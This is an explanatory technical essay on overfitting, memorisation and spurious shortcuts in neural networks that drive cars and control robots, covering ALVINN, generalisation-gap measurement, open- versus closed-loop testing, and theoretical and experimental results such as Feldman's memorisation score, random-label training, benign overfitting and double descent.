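# Overfitting and memorisation in deep networks that drive and control

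## What overfitting and memorisation mean for a network that drives or controls

A model overfits when it does well on the data or environments it was trained on at the expense of new ones. Memorisation is a narrower idea, and means that a model gives the right output for an example only because that example was in the training set. Both ideas come from work on programs that label images or predict numbers. Large neural networks now also steer cars, move robot arms and play video games. In these tasks, unlike in labelling, a wrong output changes the situation the network must respond to next.

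A driving or control system's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. For a car, the observation might be a camera image and the current speed, and the action a steering angle and a brake pressure. Training determines the rules that a neural-network policy follows, but good behaviour during training doesn't show which rules the network learned.

### From pixels to an action

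A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. In symbols, a layer turns an input x into f(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and f is the nonlinear function. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer's outputs give the action. A deep network has several such layers. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers wouldn't let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

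A network's capacity is how many different input-output assignments it can represent. If each of 1,000 road images is marked "brake" or "don't brake", there are 2 to the power of 1,000 ways to mark the set. A network with few adjustable weights can reproduce only a tiny fraction of these, so to fit the images it has to rely on something that many of them share. A network that can reproduce all of them could fit marks chosen by coin toss. That much capacity makes memorisation possible but not inevitable.

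In imitation learning, an expert drives while a recorder stores the car's sensor readings and the expert's actions. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts a network's weights in many small steps until its actions are close, on average, to the recorded ones. This is the same procedure as training an image classifier, with a steering angle in place of the label.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and after each step it receives a number called the reward, for example +1 for every metre of progress and −100 for a collision. Training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole drive. Later rewards often count for less, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ a little below 1. Some methods raise the probability of actions that brought a better return than expected. Others train a network to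 estimate the return that would follow each action, and choose the action with the highest estimate. The method is called deep RL when the policy or the estimator is a deep network.

Neither the recorded action nor the reward carries any information about why an action was right.

### The billboard at the junction

Suppose a company trains a network to copy recorded human driving in one city. At one junction, where a large billboard stands on the corner, the human driver brakes for crossing traffic. The trained network makes no errors on the recordings, but it brakes at this junction because it recognises the billboard.

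Two different faults could produce this behaviour, and the first is memorisation. Perhaps the billboard appears in a single training image that fits no pattern in the rest of the data, and the network has in effect stored that image with the answer "brake". The network may still handle other junctions properly, having only failed to learn anything useful from this one.

Or perhaps an advertiser has rented the corner site at hundreds of junctions, so that in the training data a billboard nearly always goes with braking. Now the network need not store any particular image. It has picked up a spurious association, a link between a cue and the right action that holds in the training data but is not the reason for the action. A decision rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut. This one would make the car brake on an open road beside a billboard and drive straight through a junction that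 had none. Collecting more recordings in the same city would not help much, because the link holds in those too. (Causal confusion is the related fault of an imitating policy that mistakes a correlate or an effect of the expert's action for its cause.)

Overfitting and memorisation can be hard to tell apart. If a training set contains fifty drives past one billboard, a network may learn to brake for it. The network is then using a cue shared by fifty examples, but it has learned a fact about a single street corner.

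The generalisation gap, the usual measure of the damage from overfitting, is performance on training conditions minus performance on new ones. If a policy completes 95 of 100 routes it trained on and 70 of 100 new ones, its gap is 25 points. The relative drop in its success rate is about 26 per cent, and it is not always clear which figure a paper reports. The gap is also easy to misread. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a model performing at chance level in both training and testing has a gap of zero, and that a test set may happen to be easier than the training set. They recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, not instead of it.

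*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows that the gap between training and test scores can widen without agents getting worse at either set of levels. ProcGen is a collection of video games whose levels are generated by a program, so agents can be trained on one set of levels and tested on another. In the game heist, agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88 on new levels, below the 3.15 scored by a policy that pressed buttons at random. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94 but did not change the score on new levels. The way actions are chosen during testing can also determine whether an agent beats the random policy. In the game miner, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities. The same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while the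 random policy scored 1.17. These experiments were run by one independent researcher on a small computing budget, but the remedy he proposes, measuring the random policy's score alongside the others, takes minutes.

### Why low error on recordings need not mean good driving

Unlike a classifier's mistakes, a policy's mistakes affect its next input. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the next camera image comes from a position where the human driver may never have been. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why the standard check for classifiers, testing on examples held back from training, transfers badly to RL. One is that the data an agent collects depend on its own policy. The other is that real use involves so many situations that the agent is likely to meet new ones.

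An open-loop test compares a policy's outputs with recorded actions, without letting the policy act. A closed-loop test lets the policy act, on a road or in a simulator, so its actions change what it observes next.

Two policies can have the same average open-loop error but drive differently in closed loop. Suppose one errs by one degree of steering, alternately to the left and to the right, while another errs by one degree to the left every time. In closed loop, the first car wobbles and the second leaves its lane. The average also hides when errors occur, so a policy that goes wrong only in the half-second before a junction still scores very well over an hour of driving. Another problem is that a recording contains only one response to each situation. If the human overtook a parked van and the policy would have waited behind it, an open-loop test penalises the policy for a safe choice.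 *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, raises this objection and notes that other road users do not react to the policy in open-loop tests.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that Codevilla and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop tests across 45 models. They found that mean squared error, a standard open-loop measure, correlated only weakly with closed-loop success (a coefficient of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect correlation). Three other error measures, including mean absolute error, correlated more strongly, at above 0.6.

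More recent models show the same problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven of them. UniAD had the smallest path error, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, but the second-worst closed-loop driving score, 37.72 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, 65.89, with a larger path error. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should go with better driving, but with only seven models this one could not be distinguished from chance.

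A newer open-loop score, NAVSIM, predicts closed-loop driving much better. It checks a planned path for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for progress. Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and closed-loop scores. The rankings still differ for some models. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, which they attribute to its caution, because NAVSIM hardly penalises slow driving and the closed-loop test does. Eight models, with scores collected from several papers, are thin evidence for such a high correlation. The result is enough to reject the idea that open-loop tests are worthless, but not enough to justify using them in place of closed-loop tests.

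Closed-loop testing also has a weakness, because it mostly takes place in simulators. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, leaves out benchmarks built on the popular CARLA simulator because their game-engine images and few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator. The closed-loop scores that Wang and colleagues used come from CARLA.

### Three tests of generalisation

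Even when the policy acts during a test, it matters where the test takes place. A closed-loop drive along the training route reveals little about how the policy will drive in the next town. The mildest test draws new samples from the same conditions, such as the same streets with other traffic or the same simulated robot with a different starting position. A harder test uses new environments of the same kind, such as junctions in the same city that were absent from the training data, or new levels from the same level generator. The hardest test changes the conditions themselves, with snow, another country's road markings, a different camera or a heavier robot. Such a difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

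For a long time, much RL research evaluated policies in exactly the environment they had trained on, as Kirk and colleagues note of popular benchmarks. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) found in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies for simulated robots were generally vulnerable to overfitting, particularly when test conditions differed from training, for example through added noise or a changed body mass. Choosing an algorithm by its training score, then the normal practice, led to the wrong choice for new conditions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that agents can overfit to map layouts, traffic patterns and even simulator bugs, and advises holding back whole scenarios from training instead of just different random seeds.

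The billboard example shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose most junctions in the training city have billboards and the next town has none.

| What makes the network brake | New drive, training junctions | New junctions, same city | Junctions in the next town |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored image | Mostly fails | Fails | Fails |
| The billboard on one corner | Brakes at that corner | Fails | Fails |
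| Any billboard | Brakes | Mostly brakes | Fails |
| Crossing traffic | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |

Testing at new junctions in the same city shows whether a driving network has memorised particular junctions. It shows little about whether the network brakes for billboards instead of traffic, because the test data contain the same misleading link between billboards and braking as the training data. Detecting that shortcut requires testing in conditions where the link no longer holds. A small generalisation gap on new environments of the same kind is therefore good evidence against memorisation but weak evidence against shortcuts.

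### ALVINN, an early case

These problems are older than deep learning. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University began work on ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels fed five units in a single middle layer, and these fed 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. The network had 4,950 weights, very few by present standards.

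In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau first trained a network on 1,200 artificial road images. When the artificial roads curved less than the real one, this distribution shift caused the network to fail at sharp bends. He then switched to imitation, training the network in the van while a person drove, but this caused two new problems. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never received an example of steering back from the edge. And on a long straight stretch, it received hundreds of nearly identical images, lost what it had learned about curves, and came to steer straight ahead regardless of the road's shape. Pomerleau called this overlearning. It differs from storing individual images because the harm came from the sameness of the recent examples.

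To supply the missing recoveries, he shifted each camera image in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match. To counter the repetition, he kept a store of 200 road scenes. Each cycle added 15 new images and removed 15 old ones. Ten of those removed were the images on which the network's error was lowest, usually straight stretches it already handled, and the other five were chosen at random. The random removals were meant to clear out moments when the human had steered wrongly, which would otherwise stay in the store because the network would never fit them and their error would remain high. About five minutes of human driving was enough for training.

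Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), compares three networks in closed-loop driving. Each trained on 150 metres of a paved path that ended in a long right turn, then drove a separate 100 metres of the path. The first network, trained only on live images, soon ran off the right-hand side because it had overlearned the last turn. The second, which also trained on shifted images, stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre. The third added a store of old scenes to the live and shifted images, and averaged 2.7 centimetres. All three received the same number of images, so the variety of the images made the difference. The test was short and used only one path, but the effect was large. Pomerleau later changed the rule for discarding scenes from the store to keep the average steering direction as close as possible to straight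 ahead.

The thesis also describes a real case similar to the billboard. ALVINN trained on less than two miles of highway where a strip of grass always ran along the left side. The grass formed a dark triangle in the upper corner of the camera image, and the triangle's size happened to indicate how far the van had strayed. The network gave heavy weight to that corner and largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. Its steering error more than doubled on 32 test images where a guardrail replaced the grass. Pomerleau wrote that the network would have steered off the road and crashed if it had driven that stretch on its own.

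Adding random noise to every pixel during training, the standard remedy at the time, made the problem worse because it blurred the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass intact. Pomerleau got better results by painting whole false objects into the training images or recolouring existing ones, mostly towards the upper corners. After that, the error on the guardrail images was about the same as on the whole test set. But to paint the false objects in the right places, he had to know beforehand which parts of the picture did not matter.

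## Why a large network can fit any set of examples: the mathematics

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any outputs for n different inputs of d numbers each. Pomerleau's first training set had 1,200 artificial road images of 960 pixels each, so a two-layer network with 3,360 weights could reproduce any steering angles for them, even random ones. ALVINN had more weights, 4,950, but a different shape.

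### Fitting three camera frames exactly

The network in the proof computes

c(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + w₂ max(a·x − b₂, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

The term a·x is a weighted sum of the pixels in image x, so it gives each image a single number, its position on a line. Almost any choice of the weights a puts different images at different positions. Each of the n units in the middle layer has a threshold b and outputs zero for every image below it. These units are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The proof places one threshold below the first image on the line and one between each pair of neighbours, so the first image activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on.

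This makes the output weights w easy to find. The network's output for the first image depends only on w₁, so the first target fixes w₁. Its output for the second image depends on w₁ and w₂, and w₁ is already known, so the second target fixes w₂. Each further image brings in one new unit with an output above zero, so some value of that unit's weight gives the right answer. Mathematicians call this a triangular system of equations.

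Suppose three frames from a recording have positions 1, 2 and 4, and the human driver steered +5, −5 and 0 degrees at them. A threshold of 0 falls below the first position, and thresholds of 1.5 and 3 separate the three positions.

| Position of frame | Recorded angle | Equation | Weight it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 1w₁ = 5 | w₁ = 5 |
| 2 | −5 | 2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −5 | w₂ = −30 |
| 4 | 0 | 4w₁ + 2.5w₂ + 1w₃ = 0 | w₃ = 55 |

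The network now reproduces all three angles exactly. But a new frame at position 3 activates the first two units, and the output is 3 × 5 − 1.5 × 30 = −30 degrees. That is six times the sharpest angle in the recording, although the driver steered −5 and 0 degrees in the frames on either side. At position 5 the output is +30 degrees. A perfect fit to the recording gives no information about the network's output at positions between the recorded frames. Here that output depends on where the thresholds happen to lie, and their placement is unrelated to roads.

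The weight count is so low because all n units share the same weights a. An ordinary layer, in which each unit has its own d weights, can do the same job if all its units have equal weights. The construction needs one unit per image, and ALVINN had only five units in its middle layer, so the proof does not cover it. Zhang and colleagues show that depth can replace width. A network of k layers needs only about n/k units in each layer (up to a constant factor), because each layer can handle one stretch of the line. The construction fails only if two identical images in the recordings have different targets.

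Zhang and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find weights that fit randomly labelled images, which a proof that such weights exist does not establish. This result is a problem for an older way of guaranteeing generalisation, which uses a measure of capacity to limit the gap between training and test error. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, assigns each training input a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds the closest match that any network of the given type can achieve, and averages the result over many sets of tosses. If the networks can match every set, the measure is at its maximum of 1, and the guarantee allows any gap at all. The guarantee is therefore the same for a network that has learned to steer and one that has stored random answers.

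### Memorisation as a difference of two probabilities

Since a network may fit an example with or without memorising it, a definition of memorisation needs more than the training error. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares training with the example and training without it:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i, after training on all the data] − Pr[correct on example i, after training on all the data except i].

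These are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. Suppose a company trains 100 networks on all its recordings, and 96 of them brake for the frame with the billboard. It trains another 100 without that frame, and only 8 brake. The frame's score is 0.96 − 0.08 = 0.88, so the frame counts as memorised if the cut-off is 0.5, which Feldman suggests. An ordinary junction might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, so the networks fit it but would have got it right without training on it. The score's average over all examples and random draws of the training set equals the expected generalisation gap.

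Neighbouring frames of driving video look almost the same, so if the company deletes only one, the score will be near zero even if the network has stored the street corner it shows. Fifty drives past the same billboard cause the same problem. To avoid it, the company would have to delete every frame of the corner at once.

Other researchers define memorisation differently. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists six definitions, including prediction based on spurious correlations. Feldman's score excludes most such cases, because a network trained on hundreds of frames showing billboards beside junctions will brake for a billboard in another frame whether or not that frame was in its training set.

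### Why rare cases can reward memorisation

Feldman wanted to explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit even the outliers and mislabelled examples in their training data. He treats the data as a mixture of a few common kinds of case and very many rare ones, which statisticians call a long-tailed distribution. In driving, a rare kind might be a horse-drawn cart on a roundabout.

Many kinds of case will appear only once in a training set of n examples. Some of these kinds have a true frequency of around 1/n, and fitting the one example may improve the answers on all future cases of that kind. Others are far rarer and will hardly ever recur. Fitting an example of these doesn't help, but it does no harm if the label is correct. It's impossible to tell from a single example how rare its kind is, so the best strategy is to fit them all.

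Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In his basic model, where all labels are correct,

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong).

The quantity τ is the average true frequency of the kinds of case that turn up exactly once in n draws. If a kind has frequency α, the chance that it turns up exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], where E is the average over kinds.

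Feldman takes 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. If the label is a yes or no, a model that guesses on these examples gets half of them wrong. This adds 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 4 percentage points, to the lowest achievable error of 8.5 per cent. This extra error almost disappears if all the kinds are either common or flukes, with none at a frequency near 1/n.

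Even when some labels are wrong, fitting a one-off example is still the best choice if its label is more likely to be right than any other label. But if a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the network can learn the correct answer from the other examples, and fitting the wrong label can do harm.

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that the right answer for the rare case can't be worked out from the rest of the data. A network that had learned to brake for any large object in its path could brake for the cart without memorising it. The other, which Feldman calls coupling, is that a model's answer for one example tends to carry over to others of the same kind. The three-frame network lacked coupling, since fitting the frame at position 2 did not help at position 3. Feldman proves coupling for some simple classifiers but only argues that it is likely for deep networks.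 As indirect evidence that memorising helps, he cites the lower accuracy of models trained with privacy-protecting methods, which prevent them from memorising individual labels. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, a model trained with one such method reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, against 92.8 per cent for the same model trained without it. But these methods add noise, which could lower accuracy for other reasons.

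*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends this argument, proposing that memorising rare features separately can help a model handle examples that combine them. But according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear whether theoretical results about one-off examples carry over to more typical datasets.

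### Choosing among perfect fits

Once the thresholds are fixed, a network with three units can fit the three frames perfectly only with output weights 5, −30 and 55. The norm of these weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is 62.8. If the network has two more units, with thresholds at 1 and 2, infinitely many sets of weights fit the three frames. The set with the lowest norm (19.3) gives −5.2 degrees at position 3, where the smaller network gives −30. The larger network can fit the frames with smaller weights because it isn't limited to three badly placed units.

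Training can find the perfect fit with the smallest norm without an explicit penalty on large weights. Suppose gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, changes only the output weights and starts them at zero. Each step adds a multiple of the unit outputs that a training frame produces, so the final weights are a combination of those outputs. Any other perfect fit differs from this one by a change in the weights that cancels out on every training frame. That change is at right angles to the weights found, so adding it makes the norm larger. Zhang and colleagues give this argument for linear models. It is a conjecture that training also leads to low norms when all the layers of a deep network change.

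Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained networks with a fixed random first layer on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and measured how test error changed with the number of units. As the networks grew, test error first fell and then rose, as statistics textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 units, where the networks could only just fit the data and their predictions were useless. Beyond that point, known as the interpolation threshold, the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called double descent. In a smaller demonstration, they used ReLU units to fit ten points on a graph. The norm dropped from about 695 with 40 units to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother.

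Theorists have since derived the curve exactly for several simple models, as the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes explicit that double descent does not mean a larger model always generalises better. The second descent appears only on new inputs. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) notes that on the training inputs, even with fresh noise in the labels, all perfect fits have the same expected error. A low norm isn't a reliable sign of low test error either. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of digits with a set of filters, the norm of the lowest-norm fit rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

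### When fitting noise does little harm

A human driver would not steer exactly the same way twice, so recorded steering angles contain noise, and a perfect fit reproduces that noise too. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this matters for a linear model that has more weights than examples and uses the lowest-norm perfect fit.

Whether overfitting does harm depends on how the inputs vary. A direction is a fixed pattern across the pixels, such as a left half brighter than the right, and its variance is how much the images differ in that pattern. Overfitting is benign, meaning nearly harmless, when a few directions have high variance and a very large number have low variance. The noise then spreads thinly over the many low-variance directions, and since a new image varies little in any of them, the noise hardly affects the output.

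Order the variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂, and so on. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ² × (k/n + n/R), where R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λ²ₖ₊₁ + λ²ₖ₊₂ + …),

to the expected squared error. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and k is the number of strong directions. (Formally, k is the smallest number of leading directions one can remove so that the sum of the remaining variances, divided by the largest of them, exceeds a constant times n.) R acts as a count of the weak directions, and equals their number if their variances are all the same.

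With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.001, the bracket is 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02, so very little of the noise affects the predictions. With only 2,000 weak directions, the second term alone would be 0.5. The fit must also recover the real pattern, which requires the total variance divided by the largest single variance to be small compared with n. In the first case, this ratio is 110 and n is 1,000.

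These conditions are demanding. With infinitely many directions and fixed variances, overfitting is benign only if the variances shrink from one direction to the next just barely fast enough to have a finite sum. A large but finite number of directions allows many more patterns of variances. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other ways of measuring the norm, and finds that the results can change completely when the data are not Gaussian.

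Bartlett and colleagues put the noise in the labels. In a camera frame there is also irrelevant material in the input, and Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, analyse how a model comes to store it. They split each input into a part that determines the label and a background that is unrelated to it. Then they keep the background, replace the rest, and ask how far the model's output still follows the original label. For their models,

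output on the background ≈ output without that example in training + γ × (recorded label − prediction without that example).

The factor γ measures how similar the model's internal features are for the full image and for the background alone. If a network trained without the billboard frame would brake at 0.2 of full pressure and the recorded value is 1, the surprise is the difference, 0.8. With γ at 0.3, training on the frame adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the braking whenever that billboard appears on an open road. Surprises are smaller for a model that generalises well, so it stores less of the background. The proof covers two simplified kinds of network, but experiments on standard image datasets and ordinary networks followed the same trend. The proof does not apply to billboards that stand at hundreds of junctions, because those are related to the label.

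### Memorisation that starts late in training

Capacity and norm don't account for the length of training, which matters a great deal for diffusion models. These models learn to remove noise from corrupted examples, then generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Most of them produce images, but some robot policies generate movements in the same way. A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training error could only reproduce its training examples, because the ideal noise remover for a finite set of images leads every noisy image back to one of them.

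Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that a diffusion model must train for a long time before it memorises its examples. They trained a network with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The generated faces became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000.

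The delay before copying began grew in proportion to the size of the training set even when every training step used all the photographs, so it does not arise simply because the network sees each photograph less often in a larger set. Bonnaire and colleagues' explanation is that networks first learn smooth, broad patterns, which are nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and take much longer to learn the fine detail peculiar to the training photographs. Larger networks learned both the patterns and the detail sooner. A model with ample capacity to memorise may therefore not do so if training stops in time, although with a very small training set copying can start before the model produces good output.

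### When the car's own steering selects the next frame

The results on test error assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Recorded driving violates at least the independence assumption, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames but may show only dozens of distinct situations, so using n = 36,000 in the formulas above would greatly overstate the amount of independent data.

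The second half fails once the policy is driving the car. Suppose the human driver's frames fall only at positions 1, 2 and 4. The network that outputs −30 degrees at position 3 and the one that outputs −5.2 degrees both have zero error on any number of further recordings by that driver. If a small steering mistake takes the car to position 3, the network that outputs −30 degrees makes it swerve.

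The same problem affects Feldman's estimate of the error added by leaving examples unfitted, because he calculates τ from the frequencies in the training data. By those frequencies, the view from the edge of the road, which ALVINN's training lacked, is so rare that it is barely worth fitting, but a network that drifts will see it often. Benign overfitting can also fail, but for a different reason. Each direction adds its variance times the square of the weight error in that direction, so the weight errors do little harm only while the variance stays low. If snow or a new camera makes the variance of a weak direction 100 times as large, that direction's contribution to the error also becomes 100 times as large.

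Choosing the weights with the lowest norm can make a network rely on the wrong cue. Suppose that in every braking frame a large billboard produces a signal of 10 and a distant crossing car a signal of 1, and that both signals are zero in all other frames. The lowest-norm weights that give a braking output of 1 are 10/101 for the billboard and 1/101 for the car. The billboard then supplies 99 per cent of the braking output, and when the same car crosses at a junction with no billboard, the output falls to about 0.01.

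## Experiments on single memorised examples and spurious associations in image classifiers

The mathematics shows that a large network can store its training examples, but not that it does so in practice. Researchers have mostly tested this in image classifiers, because they can corrupt labels, delete images or plant false cues.

### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after assigning each image a random class. Each image kept its random class throughout training, so a network could reach full training accuracy only by memorising the labels. They used the same networks and training settings as for the true labels.

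| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Three plain layers | 1.7 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| One plain layer | 1.2 million | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

The Inception network reached 100 per cent training accuracy with both true and random labels. Its generalisation gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, which left its test accuracy at the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because noise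 images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

The result also holds at a larger scale. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels and classified 0.11 per cent of the test images correctly. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. They still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share that were random.

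Engineers discourage overfitting with techniques called regularisation. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, for example with different cropping or brightness. With all three, the ImageNet network reached 77.8 per cent test accuracy on the true labels. It reached 73.0 per cent with augmentation alone and 59.8 per cent with none of them, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. With both dropout and weight decay, it still fitted 91.2 per cent of the random labels. AlexNet with weight decay, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Regularisation clearly helps, but it can't be the main reason these networks generalise.

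### Patterns first, noise later

A network that can memorise random labels does not necessarily learn real ones the same way. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for a single pass through a set of handwritten digits, from each of 100 different starting points. Some digits were classified correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time. When they used noise images instead, the differences in how often each image was classified correctly were about what chance would produce. If the network stored each digit separately, there would be no reason for some to be reliably easier than others.

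Arpit and colleagues then gave random labels to between 20 and 80 per cent of the training images and tracked accuracy on separate, correctly labelled images. That accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. Meanwhile, the network's decision rule became more complex, which they measured by the share of images for which a tiny change in the pixels could change the predicted class.

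*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, presents Maennel and colleagues' explanation of why networks fit common patterns before exceptions. Correctly labelled images of one class push the network's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while wrongly labelled images push in conflicting directions and their effects largely cancel. Once the network has fitted the common pattern, the correctly labelled images produce little error, and further changes to the weights come mainly from the exceptions. Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models also fitted common patterns first.

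Stopping training early can therefore limit the harm from wrong labels, or from moments in a driving recording when the human steered badly. It does not protect against shortcuts, such as a billboard that appears at hundreds of junctions, because the billboard is a pattern shared by many training examples and the network may learn it early.

Arpit and colleagues disagree in part with Zhang and colleagues about regularisation. They found that dropout, especially when combined with training on deliberately altered images, could greatly slow how fast networks fitted random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also reports that dropout reduces memorisation. But these results don't show that a network can learn real data without memorising any of it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and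 Why*, object that even the regularised networks memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly.

### Which images does a network memorise?

Feldman's memorisation score compares a network's accuracy on an example after training with and without it. Calculating the score directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang needed far fewer because they trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the images, then used it as a "with" result for those images and a "without" result for the rest. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks, so each image was in the training sample of about 1,400 and missing from about 600.

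About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more for memorisation. Deleting them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for the same number of randomly chosen images, so the memorised images contributed slightly more to accuracy than average ones. Some of the high-scoring images were unusual but correctly labelled photographs, and others were outliers or labelling mistakes, so the deletion removed useless examples along with useful ones. Memorisation mattered much less on handwritten digits, where each class has thousands of similar examples.

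Feldman's theory also predicts that memorising one rare example should help with particular new examples of the same kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for such pairs in ImageNet. In each pair, the training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raise accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect that large. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. This is good evidence that a network can use a stored example on a new one. A driving network might similarly use one recording of a horse-drawn cart to brake for another cart. The results also suggest that any single example helps with few new ones.

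To save computing time, they tried keeping the earlier layers of one fully trained network and retraining only the last layer on each random sample. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and it failed completely to detect memorised images. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, and their outputs evidently made the memorised ones easy to classify even when the last layer had never trained on them. Most of the memorisation therefore takes place before the last layer, at least on this dataset.

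### Larger models memorise some images less and others more

Lukasik and colleagues used the same method, with 400 random samples per setting, to compare networks of different sizes. On CIFAR-100, they trained ResNets, a common family of classifiers, with between 8 and 110 layers. The average memorisation score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly. The score is the accuracy on images in the training sample minus the accuracy on images left out of it. At about 20 layers, the first reached 100 per cent while the second kept improving, so the difference shrank. On ImageNet, the networks never reached full training accuracy, and the average score kept rising with network size.

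In larger networks, more images had memorisation scores near zero and more had scores near one, which the average doesn't show. If one ignores changes smaller than 0.1, the score fell with model size for only 10.5 per cent of the images in CIFAR-100. It rose and then fell for 18.7 per cent, rose for 29.8 per cent, and hardly changed for 39.5 per cent. These counts, from Lukasik and colleagues, don't support the claim in their abstract that memorisation decreases with model size for most examples.

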